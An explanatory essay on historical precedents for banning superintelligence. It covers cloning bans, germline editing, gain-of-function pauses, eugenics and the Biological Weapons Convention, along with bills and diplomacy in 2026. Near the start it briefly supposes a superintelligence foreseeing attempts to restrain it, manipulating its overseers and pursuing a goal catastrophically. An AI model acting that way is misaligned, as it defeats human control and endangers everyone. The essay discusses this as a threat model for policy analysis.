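# Bioweapon, cloning and nuclear precedents in the case for banning superintelligence

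## What the calls for a ban ask, and what a precedent can show

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a hypothetical form of AI that would substantially outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups of researchers and campaigners called for a halt to its development or a ban. Many cited historical precedents. States renounced biological weapons in a 1972 treaty, most countries have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and many outlaw the cloning of children. How much each precedent helps the argument depends on what an advocate uses it to prove and how closely it resembles the case of AI.

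People who call for a ban believe that nobody could control a superintelligence. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, divides this concern into a control problem and an alignment problem. The control problem is whether people could contain or switch off a machine more capable than they are. Licences, liability and sanctions all depend on the state's power to compel obedience, but a superintelligence might foresee each attempt to restrain it, or might manipulate the people in charge into leaving it alone. The alignment problem is whether its goals would match human values. A machine whose goals did not match could cause disaster without malice. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips wrecks the world by pursuing that goal very efficiently. Advocates of a ban add that developers train a model by adjusting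 its internal numbers until its behaviour looks right, and cannot yet reliably tell from those numbers what goals the model has acquired.

The bleakest view comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose *Summary* of a draft treaty says catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Many AI researchers find that far too confident, but the case for a ban can rest on a weaker claim. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who supports a 2025 statement, relies only on the developers' own admission of a significant chance of extinction (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

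Most advocates turn to governments because of competition. MIRI's researchers describe a coordination problem in which every state gains from more capable AI and fears falling behind its rivals, even though none would gain from a machine that escapes control.

### The calls from 2023 to 2025

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
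- **March 2023:** Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied in *Time* that six months was far too little and called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs.
- **November 2023:** Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model.
- **October 2024:** Miotti and colleagues proposed in *A Narrow Path* that states forbid the development of superintelligence for twenty years.
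- **March 2025:** Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, argued in *Keep the Future Human* for hard limits on computing power to keep developers from building general AI at and above the human level.
- **September 2025:** Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a draft treaty in its online supplement.
- **October 2025:** FLI launched the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development is safe and the public supports it.
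- **November 2025:** MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a model agreement of fifteen articles, to begin between the United States and China.

A pause is a short halt, often voluntary. A moratorium suspends an activity, usually by agreement, while a prohibition bans it for good or until stated conditions hold. FLI's 2023 letter asked laboratories to pause for months. The proposals from 2024 on mostly ask governments for a halt lasting decades or a ban with no end date. This difference affects which precedents are useful, because a government can learn little about holding a rival power to a treaty from a case where scientists stopped their own work for a while.

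### Three uses of a precedent

Precedents are most often used to show that restraint is possible. Sceptics often claim that nobody can stop a technology once it becomes feasible, and a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that sweeping. MIRI's researchers use nuclear non-proliferation in this way when they write that the international community "knows how to solve this kind of problem". A more careful sceptic claims only that states will not give up something very valuable that their rivals also want and that a cheat could build in secret. To refute that claim, a precedent must be a case where restraint succeeded despite all of those features.

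Other advocates use precedents to argue that superintelligence belongs among the things nobody should make. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the sponsors of a bill in the US Congress, compare the bill's maximum sentence of twenty years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Advocates who argue this way have to identify the feature that made the other things objectionable and show that superintelligence has it too. They don't have to show that the earlier bans worked, since states may break a ban even on something they sincerely think abhorrent.

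It is hard to name one feature that superintelligence shares with all three precedents. Chesterman gives existential risk as the justification for the nuclear and biological regimes, which would also apply to superintelligence if advocates of a ban are right about the danger. He also lists human cloning among the "red lines" that countries have drawn. But human cloning never threatened humanity's survival, so anyone who groups it with bioweapons needs a different shared feature or two separate arguments.

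People who draft treaties have a more practical use for precedents, as templates. MIRI's team modelled its opening prohibition on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It based its rules for gathering AI chips into inspected sites on START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic arms, and its short-notice inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). How well a template works depends on how well the old mechanism suits what the new treaty would control. START I inspectors dealt with missiles and bombers, which are large, few and slow to build, whereas a trained AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy.

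MIRI's researchers concede that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so they focus on the hardware instead. Most AI chips come from one designer, NVIDIA, and one manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The borrowed inspection rules therefore depend on the assumption that whoever controls the chips controls the AI. The researchers do not fully trust that assumption to hold over time, because better algorithms reduce the hardware a dangerous system needs, so they would also restrict some research.

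The same case can pass one of these tests and fail another. MIRI's team names the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of the great powers, as one source of precedent. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. The treaty is therefore weak evidence that rivals can restrain themselves for long, but a drafter can still learn from it how to write a numerical limit, and perhaps how such a limit fails.

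Some comparisons with nuclear weapons and disease are not precedents. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to give the danger of human extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three companies that went on building more capable systems. They could do so without contradiction, because people who agree that AI ranks with these dangers can still disagree about the remedy. Governments handle pandemics with surveillance, vaccines and quarantine. They have tried to prevent nuclear war largely by deterrence, with thousands of warheads still in service. To argue from the statement to a ban, an advocate also has to cite a case of actual renunciation, such as the treaty against biological weapons or the promise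 of most states not to acquire nuclear ones.

### The selection problem

Lists of precedents tend to contain successes because their compilers are looking for them. Chesterman writes that prohibition alone seldom halts the spread of a technology and may drive it underground or offshore, but he then gives cloning and biological and chemical weapons as positive examples. He does not say how many bans have succeeded or failed, so a reader cannot tell whether the successes are three out of five or three out of fifty.

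Whether a precedent looks like a success can depend on where its history starts. The ban on chemical weapons looks like one if the history starts in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. But the Hague conference of 1899 had already produced a declaration against projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders, which the definition did not cover because they were not projectiles, and both sides were soon firing gas shells as well. A history that starts in 1899 therefore includes a failed ban and a great many casualties before the treaty that advocates cite.

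A precedent can also mislead when no state much wanted the banned technology. Under the Seabed Treaty of 1971, states agreed not to place nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, and as far as anyone knows they have kept their word. But states gave up very little, because submarines already did the same job better. The treaty shows that states can sign and keep an agreement, but it is weak evidence that they would give up a technology they wanted.

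The bias can also run in the other direction. When an early agreement works so well that nobody ever builds the forbidden thing, it leaves no dramatic history, and later writers may conclude that nobody wanted to build it. Evidence of demand distinguishes successful restraint from lack of interest. That evidence could be programmes that governments ran before the ban, cheating after it, or visible sacrifices that the parties made to comply.

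Selecting only successful precedents weakens some of the three uses more than others. One good case is enough to show that restraint is possible, however many other bans have failed. An argument about which things nobody should build hardly depends on success rates. But selection weakens any estimate of how likely a ban on superintelligence would be to hold. It also weakens templates drawn only from treaties that lasted, because a drafter learns at least as much from those that failed.

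Critics raise three objections to a ban, whichever precedent its advocates cite. The first is that inspectors could not verify compliance, because forbidden computation looks like permitted computation from the outside. The second is that nobody can define superintelligence precisely enough to outlaw it before it exists. The third is that many governments and companies think AI is too valuable to give up, for medicine and economic growth as much as for military strength.

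### Where the calls stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no national legislature appears to have enacted a ban, but the campaign for one has grown. According to Chesterman, some 68,000 people had signed the Statement on Superintelligence by late 2025. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Miotti urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. More significantly, legislators have begun to write bills.

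In the United States, Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced a House version a day later. Both bills went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The House bill would also pause the training or modification of any system trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations (FLOP) until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that about thirty models had passed that threshold by 2025. The sponsors also set a lower bar for superintelligence than FLI does. Their summary covers an AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, whereas FLI means one that outperforms all humans at most of them.

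Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Its chances have improved a little since Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, as the Hong Kong outlet HK01 reported in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari asked her party to make the pause and the ban its priority from the first day of the new session. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, when the present Congress ends, and President Donald Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and he has ordered federal documents to use "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil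 Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September, with a second reading due on 13 November. More than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to seek an international agreement. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reported the government's answer that the bill was not the right approach. Burnham has since moved some way towards the campaigners, at least in how he describes the danger. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point" and that he wanted the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the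 sand* sets out four guardrails, none of which is a ban: human oversight, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping the technology out of the wrong hands.

The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted for a ban on superintelligence in early November. Dave Rollo, who wrote the measure, admits that the city cannot enforce it at present, but he hopes that hundreds of cities will copy it until national lawmakers have to respond. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, told Indiana Public Media that the ban was like outlawing drugs that are "too strong" without saying how strong that is (*Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, 2026).

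Any treaty of the kind MIRI's team envisions would need both the United States and China. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Soon afterwards, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the White House, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the two presidents had simply agreed to call AI "super intelligence", so the name doesn't show that the talks will focus on superintelligence in particular.

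Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda as shared testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding. Trump said on the same trip that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two sides set their next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網.

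MIRI's researchers expected an agreement to come in stages, with communication channels between officials early on and verifiable limits on training later. An incident channel fits the early stages. Neither government has publicly offered the other a limit on training.

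## Human cloning and the other examples in the 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the letter that asked for a six-month pause, contains one sentence of history: "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society." A footnote lists human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples. Germline modification changes DNA in a way that a person's descendants will inherit. Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new abilities, and the controversial experiments make it deadlier or help it to spread.

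FLI did not say who had paused each of its examples, or when. Only gain-of-function research was paused in the ordinary sense, when the US government stopped funding some of it in 2014 and resumed in 2017. Governments banned human cloning before anyone knew how to do it, and most of those bans have no end date. Many countries had also outlawed germline changes well before a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Governments practiced eugenics themselves and eventually gave it up.

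Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) defended it with a different precedent, the Asilomar conference of 1975. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues had asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. Researchers complied. Seven months later, the conference in California replaced the halt with safety rules that still prohibited a few experiments. FLI credits those rules with "huge progress in biotechnology".

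Asilomar resembles a six-month pause much more closely than any example in the footnote does, but it is a weak precedent for a ban lasting decades, because Berg's group expected the experiments to resume. Human cloning is a better precedent for a long ban, because dozens of countries have outlawed it and, as far as anyone knows, nobody has done it.

### The bans that followed Dolly

Reproductive cloning produces a child who is a genetic copy of an existing person. In the usual method, somatic cell nuclear transfer, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell from the individual being copied, then starts the egg dividing with a jolt of electricity. If an embryo forms, a doctor can place it in a womb. Researchers at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh used this method to make Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, after about 250 failures.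 In *Human reproductive cloning*, the Stanford law professor Greely (2020) recalls that when the news came out in February 1997, governments rushed to ban human cloning, or to announce that they already had, although nobody had yet tried it.

A few countries had laws that covered human cloning. *Variations and voids*, a 2004 survey of cloning law, lists acts in Germany (1990), Iceland (1996), Finland (1999), Greece (2002), South Korea (2003) and France (2004). Israel chose a moratorium in 1999, and India had only guidelines. The British government believed that its 1990 law on embryos covered cloning until a court ruled otherwise in November 2001. The act defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, and cloning involves no sperm. Parliament passed a short act against reproductive cloning within three weeks of the ruling.

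Citing UNESCO, the American investigative newsroom the Center for Public Integrity reported in the early 2000s that fewer than 30 of 191 countries had outlawed reproductive cloning. Later counts reach about 70, though compilers differ on whether to include non-binding guidelines.

The main international ban in force is the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol on the Prohibition of Cloning Human Beings* (1998), which outlaws any intervention "seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being", living or dead. It defines "genetically identical" as sharing the same nuclear gene set, so the ban covers every technique, including those nobody has invented yet. A laboratory could check a suspected clone with an ordinary DNA test, but no comparable test exists for superintelligence.

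The drafters argued that deliberately making genetic copies of people treats human beings as instruments, offends human dignity, and could harm those involved medically and psychologically. These are good reasons for a ban, but they concern only the people involved in the procedure and the resulting child, so they do not fit FLI's description of technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects on society".

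The protocol came into force in March 2001, and 24 states had ratified it by November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Germany and the United Kingdom never signed it, while France, Italy and Sweden signed but did not ratify. Germany, France and the United Kingdom nonetheless have their own bans on cloning. The protocol provides for no inspectors, and a party can leave at a few months' notice. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits reproductive cloning.

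### Why the United Nations never agreed on a treaty

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide convention against reproductive cloning, and the UN General Assembly set up a committee to consider one. The proposal ran into difficulty over a related technique, research cloning (also called therapeutic cloning), in which scientists make a cloned embryo, take stem cells from it after a few days and destroy it. They hoped to grow tissue that a patient's immune system would accept. Opponents objected that the technique creates a human life in order to end it.

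The record of the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* shows that states were backing rival drafts by the autumn of 2003. Costa Rica, the United States and more than 40 others wanted to ban all human cloning. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and ten others wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country decide about research cloning. Scientists mostly took the second view. Lorenzi's *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* reported that 63 science academies supported a universal ban on reproductive cloning but wanted research cloning to stay legal.

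The US delegate would not accept that compromise. According to *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN*, an account by the conservative campaign group C-Fam, the delegate said that allowing scientists to produce embryos for destruction was "an equal affront to human life and dignity". On 6 November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with Britain, China, France and Germany in favour.

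A year later the states gave up on a treaty and settled for a nonbinding declaration, which the General Assembly adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. One diplomat called the text intentionally ambiguous, according to The Scientist's *UN bans reproductive cloning*.

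Many of the states that voted against the United Nations declaration on cloning wanted to ban the cloning of babies. After the vote, China and India both repeated their opposition to reproductive cloning, according to the UN press release. Singapore's representative said states were still unanimous in opposing it. Britain's representative said the convention was lost because some states refused to let others permit research cloning under strict controls.

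Reproductive cloning had no public defenders at the negotiations, but it escaped a worldwide ban because enough states on each side preferred no treaty to the other side's treaty. Negotiators on superintelligence could meet the same obstacle. Few governments would defend a machine that nobody can control, but limits strict enough to prevent one may also restrict AI that governments want. Campaigners who try to restrict both could lose states that would have signed a narrower treaty. Advocates can point out that the lack of a cloning treaty did no visible harm, because no cloned child followed, but how much this should reassure them depends on why none did.

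### American law and the cloned monkeys

The quarrel over research cloning also kept Congress from passing a ban. According to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a report that favours a ban, the House of Representatives passed a bill against all human cloning in July 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003. The Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a bill against reproductive cloning alone, by 213 votes to 204. Congress does not appear to have passed a ban since.

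The United States does have some legal limits on human cloning, however. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to the boards that oversee research at universities and hospitals. It told them that anyone who wanted to clone a human being needed its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. When The New Atlantis published its report, some time after May 2013, seven states had banned all human cloning, ten had banned only reproductive cloning, and more than half had no cloning law.

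For most of these years, legislators were debating something nobody could do. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk claimed to have cloned human embryos, but his work was fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs trying to clone primate embryos. It obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007 and from cloned human embryos in 2013. In January 2018 a Chinese team led by Qiang Sun and Zhen Liu reported the first live monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. Greely writes that about 80 embryos led to six pregnancies and two births.

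Since March 2021, China's criminal code has made it a crime to implant a cloned or gene-edited human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. As of late 2026, anyone who tries to clone a human risks prison in China and much of Europe, and a refusal from the FDA in the United States. Many other countries have no specific law against human cloning.

### Why no cloned child is known

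Greely finds the absence of cloned children "a real mystery", partly because so many people once promised to produce one. Discover's *A Clone of One's Own*, written about a year after the news of Dolly, treated the first human clone as only a matter of time. The physicist Richard Seed and the fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos said they would clone a human. So did the Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believed aliens had instructed them to. Their company, Clonaid, claimed 14 cloned children by 2004 but let nobody test them, and few people believed it. By 2013, human cloning had become more realistic, but the announcements had stopped.

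The law can explain only part of this. The FDA stopped the Raëlians' work at a laboratory in West Virginia, but their company, Clonaid, then moved to the Bahamas. Mitalipov worked in Oregon, which had no cloning law, and there was no federal ban, but he did not try to start a pregnancy. There is also no credible evidence of a human clone from any of the many countries that never outlawed cloning. If laws were the main restraint, at least a few clones would probably have appeared in places without them.

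Biological obstacles largely explain why no one cloned humans in the early years. Jaenisch and Wilmut (2001), in *Don't Clone Humans!*, warned that animal cloning was inefficient and risky. Robert Lanza, another cloning researcher, told Scientific American that about 25 percent of cloned animals have overt problems, and compared human cloning to putting a baby on a rocket with an even chance of blowing up. Darnovsky (2018), in *First monkeys, and then us?*, suggested that the controversy had faded partly because scientists could not clone other primates. The cloned monkeys that a Chinese team reported in 2018 weakened that barrier but did not remove it. At the team's success rate, a cloner would need about 40 embryos and three pregnancies for every live birth.

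Scientists in the field also see no point in cloning a person. "No one's really suggested any good reason for doing it," the developmental biologist Robin Lovell-Badge told Weintraub in *Cloning's Long Legacy*. Bereaved parents would not get their child back, because upbringing and chance shape a person as well as genes, and he thinks the result would only add to their grief. The medical case for cloned embryos has also weakened. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have been able to turn ordinary skin cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can grow into any tissue and require no egg or embryo. Now that researchers have these cells and CRISPR, a tool for cutting and changing DNA at a chosen place, only a handful of laboratories still work on cloning.

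Greely agrees that the newer techniques drew attention away from cloning, but he doubts that the public absorbed the lesson about genes and identity. He notes that there are still grieving parents, ambitious young scientists and vain billionaires, and he cannot see why none of them has tried to clone a person.

Some news from 2026 supports him a little. MIT Technology Review reported that the founder of R3 Bio, a California startup, had pitched investors on "brainless clones" that could serve as spare bodies. The company denies any intent to create human clones, according to Futurism's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies*. In July the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson described a "baby" clone of himself in a petri dish. *Everything We Know About Bryan Johnson's 'Clone'* (Prada, 2026) reported that experts thought he meant reprogrammed stem cells. Rich people still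 find the idea attractive, but neither case involved a plan to raise a cloned child.

The most likely explanation is weak demand and high risk. Couples who want a child have easier ways to have one, and a doctor who tried cloning would probably cause miscarriages and sick babies before a healthy birth. Law and disgust deter people further. Jose Cibelli, an early researcher on cloned human embryos, was asked about R3 Bio's reported plans and listed illegality, safety and the lack of an artificial womb among the barriers.

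### How to recognise a ban that nobody tested

A ban deserves credit for restraint only if someone wanted the banned thing, could have made it, and held back because of the ban. The evidence would be stronger if the thing appeared in countries without the ban but not in countries with it.

The history of cloning provides very little evidence of this kind because, as far as anyone knows, nobody has both wanted to clone a human and been able to. Seed, Zavos and Clonaid wanted to from 1997 to the mid-2000s but lacked the ability, while Mitalipov and others, who have had much of the ability since 2013, have not wanted to. The FDA's action against the Raëlians comes closest to enforcement, but the laboratory it stopped almost certainly could not have cloned anyone.

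In AI, the same companies want to build the technology and have at least some of the ability to do so. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ describes AI that rivals the best humans at almost any task as the stated goal of many commercial laboratories, and they have the staff and computers to pursue it. Cloning still refutes the claim that people always use a technology once it becomes feasible, but it offers no evidence that a ban can stop people who badly want to break it and are able to.

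### Germline editing

Germline editing has come much closer to a real test. The legal barriers to it are older than the technology. The Oviedo Convention of 1997, the parent treaty of the European cloning protocol, forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of a person's descendants (quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998*). A survey described in the Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) found that 96 of 106 countries had laws, guidelines or other policies relevant to such editing. About 75 of them prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has since 2015 used a clause in the FDA's budget to forbid the agency to consider any application to do so.

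Scientists had also set themselves a rule. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed with heritable gene editing in people until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had used CRISPR on embryos to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Twin girls had already been born, and a third child followed some months later.

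Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited what He Jiankui did but set no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time. The criminal provision of 2021 added the missing penalty.

He Jiankui had the wish, the skill and a medical pretext that Clonaid's founders lacked, and neither the guidelines nor his colleagues' disapproval stopped him. The prohibition has been more effective since then. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called such work premature, and he does not appear to have gone ahead. Greely thinks He Jiankui's sentence may have deterred others, or at least made them more careful about where they work.

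People who want to edit embryos have begun to campaign against the rule. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. At the end of September its founder, Cathy Tie, published an opinion piece in the journal *Trends in Genetics* that set off a new dispute among scientists. The company is testing its methods on cells and arguing for a change in the law rather than looking for a clinic abroad. This is some evidence that the law binds it, and better evidence than anything in the history of cloning. The campaign also suggests how such a ban might end, because an objection based on safety weakens as the technique improves.

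Advocates of a ban on superintelligence can fairly cite germline editing as a case where governments repaired a prohibition after someone broke it. But He Jiankui's breach affected three children and their families, and the authorities had time to discover it, prosecute him and rewrite the law. If the campaigners are right about superintelligence, nobody would have that time after the first successful violation. Their ban would have to prevent even the first violation, which the prohibition on germline editing failed to do.

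### Gain-of-function research and eugenics

Gain-of-function research has been halted several times. In 2011, two teams found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced that they would suspend such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. They resumed when they judged that health authorities had had time to explain the benefits and review the safety rules.

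The US government imposed the next halt in October 2014, after a series of accidents in which federal laboratories mishandled anthrax, smallpox and bird flu. It stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous to mammals, and it asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. Privately funded laboratories and other countries could continue the work. Officials later exempted several projects, and the pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a system for reviewing risky proposals one at a time. The pause had been over for more than five years when FLI cited this research in 2023.

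American policy has since become more restrictive again. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight. He also gave officials 120 days to write a new policy for such research at home and suspended its federal funding until they did. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. Like the 2014 pause, the suspension applies to federally funded research. The order asked for a separate plan to deal with research the government does not fund.

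This history is quite a good model for FLI's letter. A government halted a narrow class of experiments that scientists wanted to do, and maintained the halt for three years while it worked out better rules. But the history is a poor model for a prohibition across rival states, because officials only had to stop funding the experiments. Most leading AI companies depend on private capital and customers, so a government that wanted to stop them would need a power other than withholding its own funding.

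Eugenics was a belief that societies should improve their hereditary stock, together with the policies that governments built on it, so it does not belong on a list of technologies. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. More than 30 American states eventually had such laws, and they sterilised over 60,000 people. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 under a 1933 law, and Sweden kept its own sterilisation law until the 1970s. The surgery was ordinary and remains legal for people who choose it.

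Legislatures repealed their eugenics laws one at a time over several decades, after the Nazis had discredited the idea and civil rights campaigners had taken up the victims' cause. No government paused eugenics to study the risks. The example shows that a society can come to find a whole policy abhorrent, which may encourage campaigners who want people to see superintelligence that way. But the change came after governments had injured hundreds of thousands of people, and advocates of a ban on superintelligence want governments to act before the harm occurs.

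### Professional norms and the AI industry

Advocates have a good answer to the complaint that nobody tested the ban on cloning. They can argue that the people who wanted to clone humans lacked the ability because the scientists who had it would not help them. Ian Wilmut, who led the work on Dolly, said in 2001 that he and Jaenisch would never favour copying a person. After Mitalipov's team cloned human embryos, other laboratories quickly repeated the work, so several groups had at least part of the skill that Clonaid had lacked. As far as anyone knows, none of them tried to start a pregnancy. A scientist who helped a would-be cloner would have risked a career. On this account, there were few prosecutions because the norm deterred scientists before they attempted to clone anyone.

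There is probably much truth in this, but cloning is weak evidence for it, because scientists who see no point in an experiment give up nothing by declining to do it. The pauses in recombinant DNA and bird flu research are better evidence, because the researchers who stopped badly wanted to continue. The first pause lasted seven months and the second about a year. He Jiankui's case shows the weakness of relying on colleagues. Several American scientists knew something of his plans beforehand, and none raised the alarm publicly.

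FLI had some reason to think that norms might also work in AI. It pointed out in its FAQ that its request concerned only "a very small pool of actors" able to train models beyond GPT-4. It also believed that the laboratories wanted to pause but kept going for fear of one another. If so, a joint promise would relieve the pressure on all of them.

The pool was indeed small, but its members answered to different people. Biologists in the 1970s depended heavily on public grants, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made the Asilomar rules a condition of its funding. A cloner needs egg donors, women willing to carry very risky pregnancies, and a doctor who could lose their licence, and any of them can refuse. AI engineers need no licence, and their employers answer to investors. One scientist Weintraub interviewed noted that cloning research had very little funding by the late 2010s.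 By contrast, Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI two months before FLI published its letter.

A norm's effect also depends on who holds it. The objectors to human cloning included the people with the rarest skills, so their refusal removed much of the available talent. The best-known researchers who signed the 2023 letter, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, worked at universities and did not run the laboratories it addressed. A few DeepMind scientists also signed, but their employer could continue without their approval. No leading laboratory paused in response, and by July Elon Musk, one of the most prominent signatories, had announced his own AI company.

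The Future of Life Institute asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not quickly agree on a pause. Norms could still help a government enforce one, since inspectors need expert advice and insiders willing to report a breach. Several of He Jiankui's confidants disapproved of his plan but did not report it, so a moratorium on AI would need to give such people somewhere to report and protect them when they did.

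## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 was the first treaty among many states to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It is a much better test of whether a ban can hold than human cloning is, because several governments knew how to make biological weapons, wanted them and held large stocks, while nobody able to clone a human being is known to have wanted to. One of the treaty's founding members broke it on a very large scale.

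Some writers cite the convention as a limit that states have already set. Chesterman, for example, lists biological weapons beside human cloning. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a ban on frontier AI would need real monitoring and strict enforcement, and that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties offer "some precedent for ways to verify compliance".

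The BWC, unlike the nuclear and chemical treaties, has no inspectors, and it has no formal procedure for checking whether its members comply. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024), which compares five security arrangements to draw lessons for AI, explains that members rely on one another's promises and on information that governments volunteer. The BWC is therefore the wrong treaty to cite as a model for verification. Its history is more useful as evidence of what can happen when states ban something valuable and do not check compliance.

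### From the Geneva Protocol to Nixon's decision

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. It did not ban developing or storing them, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so for them it was in effect a promise not to strike first. Japan signed but did not ratify until 1970, and its army used biological weapons in China during the Second World War. Britain, Canada, the United States and the Soviet Union all had biological weapons programmes by the end of that war.

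The American programme was still running when Richard Nixon became president in 1969. On 25 November he renounced biological warfare altogether, ordered the destruction of the stocks and limited further research to defence, such as vaccines. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. He said that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction" and that he hoped the American example would contribute to peace (quoted in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026)). Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

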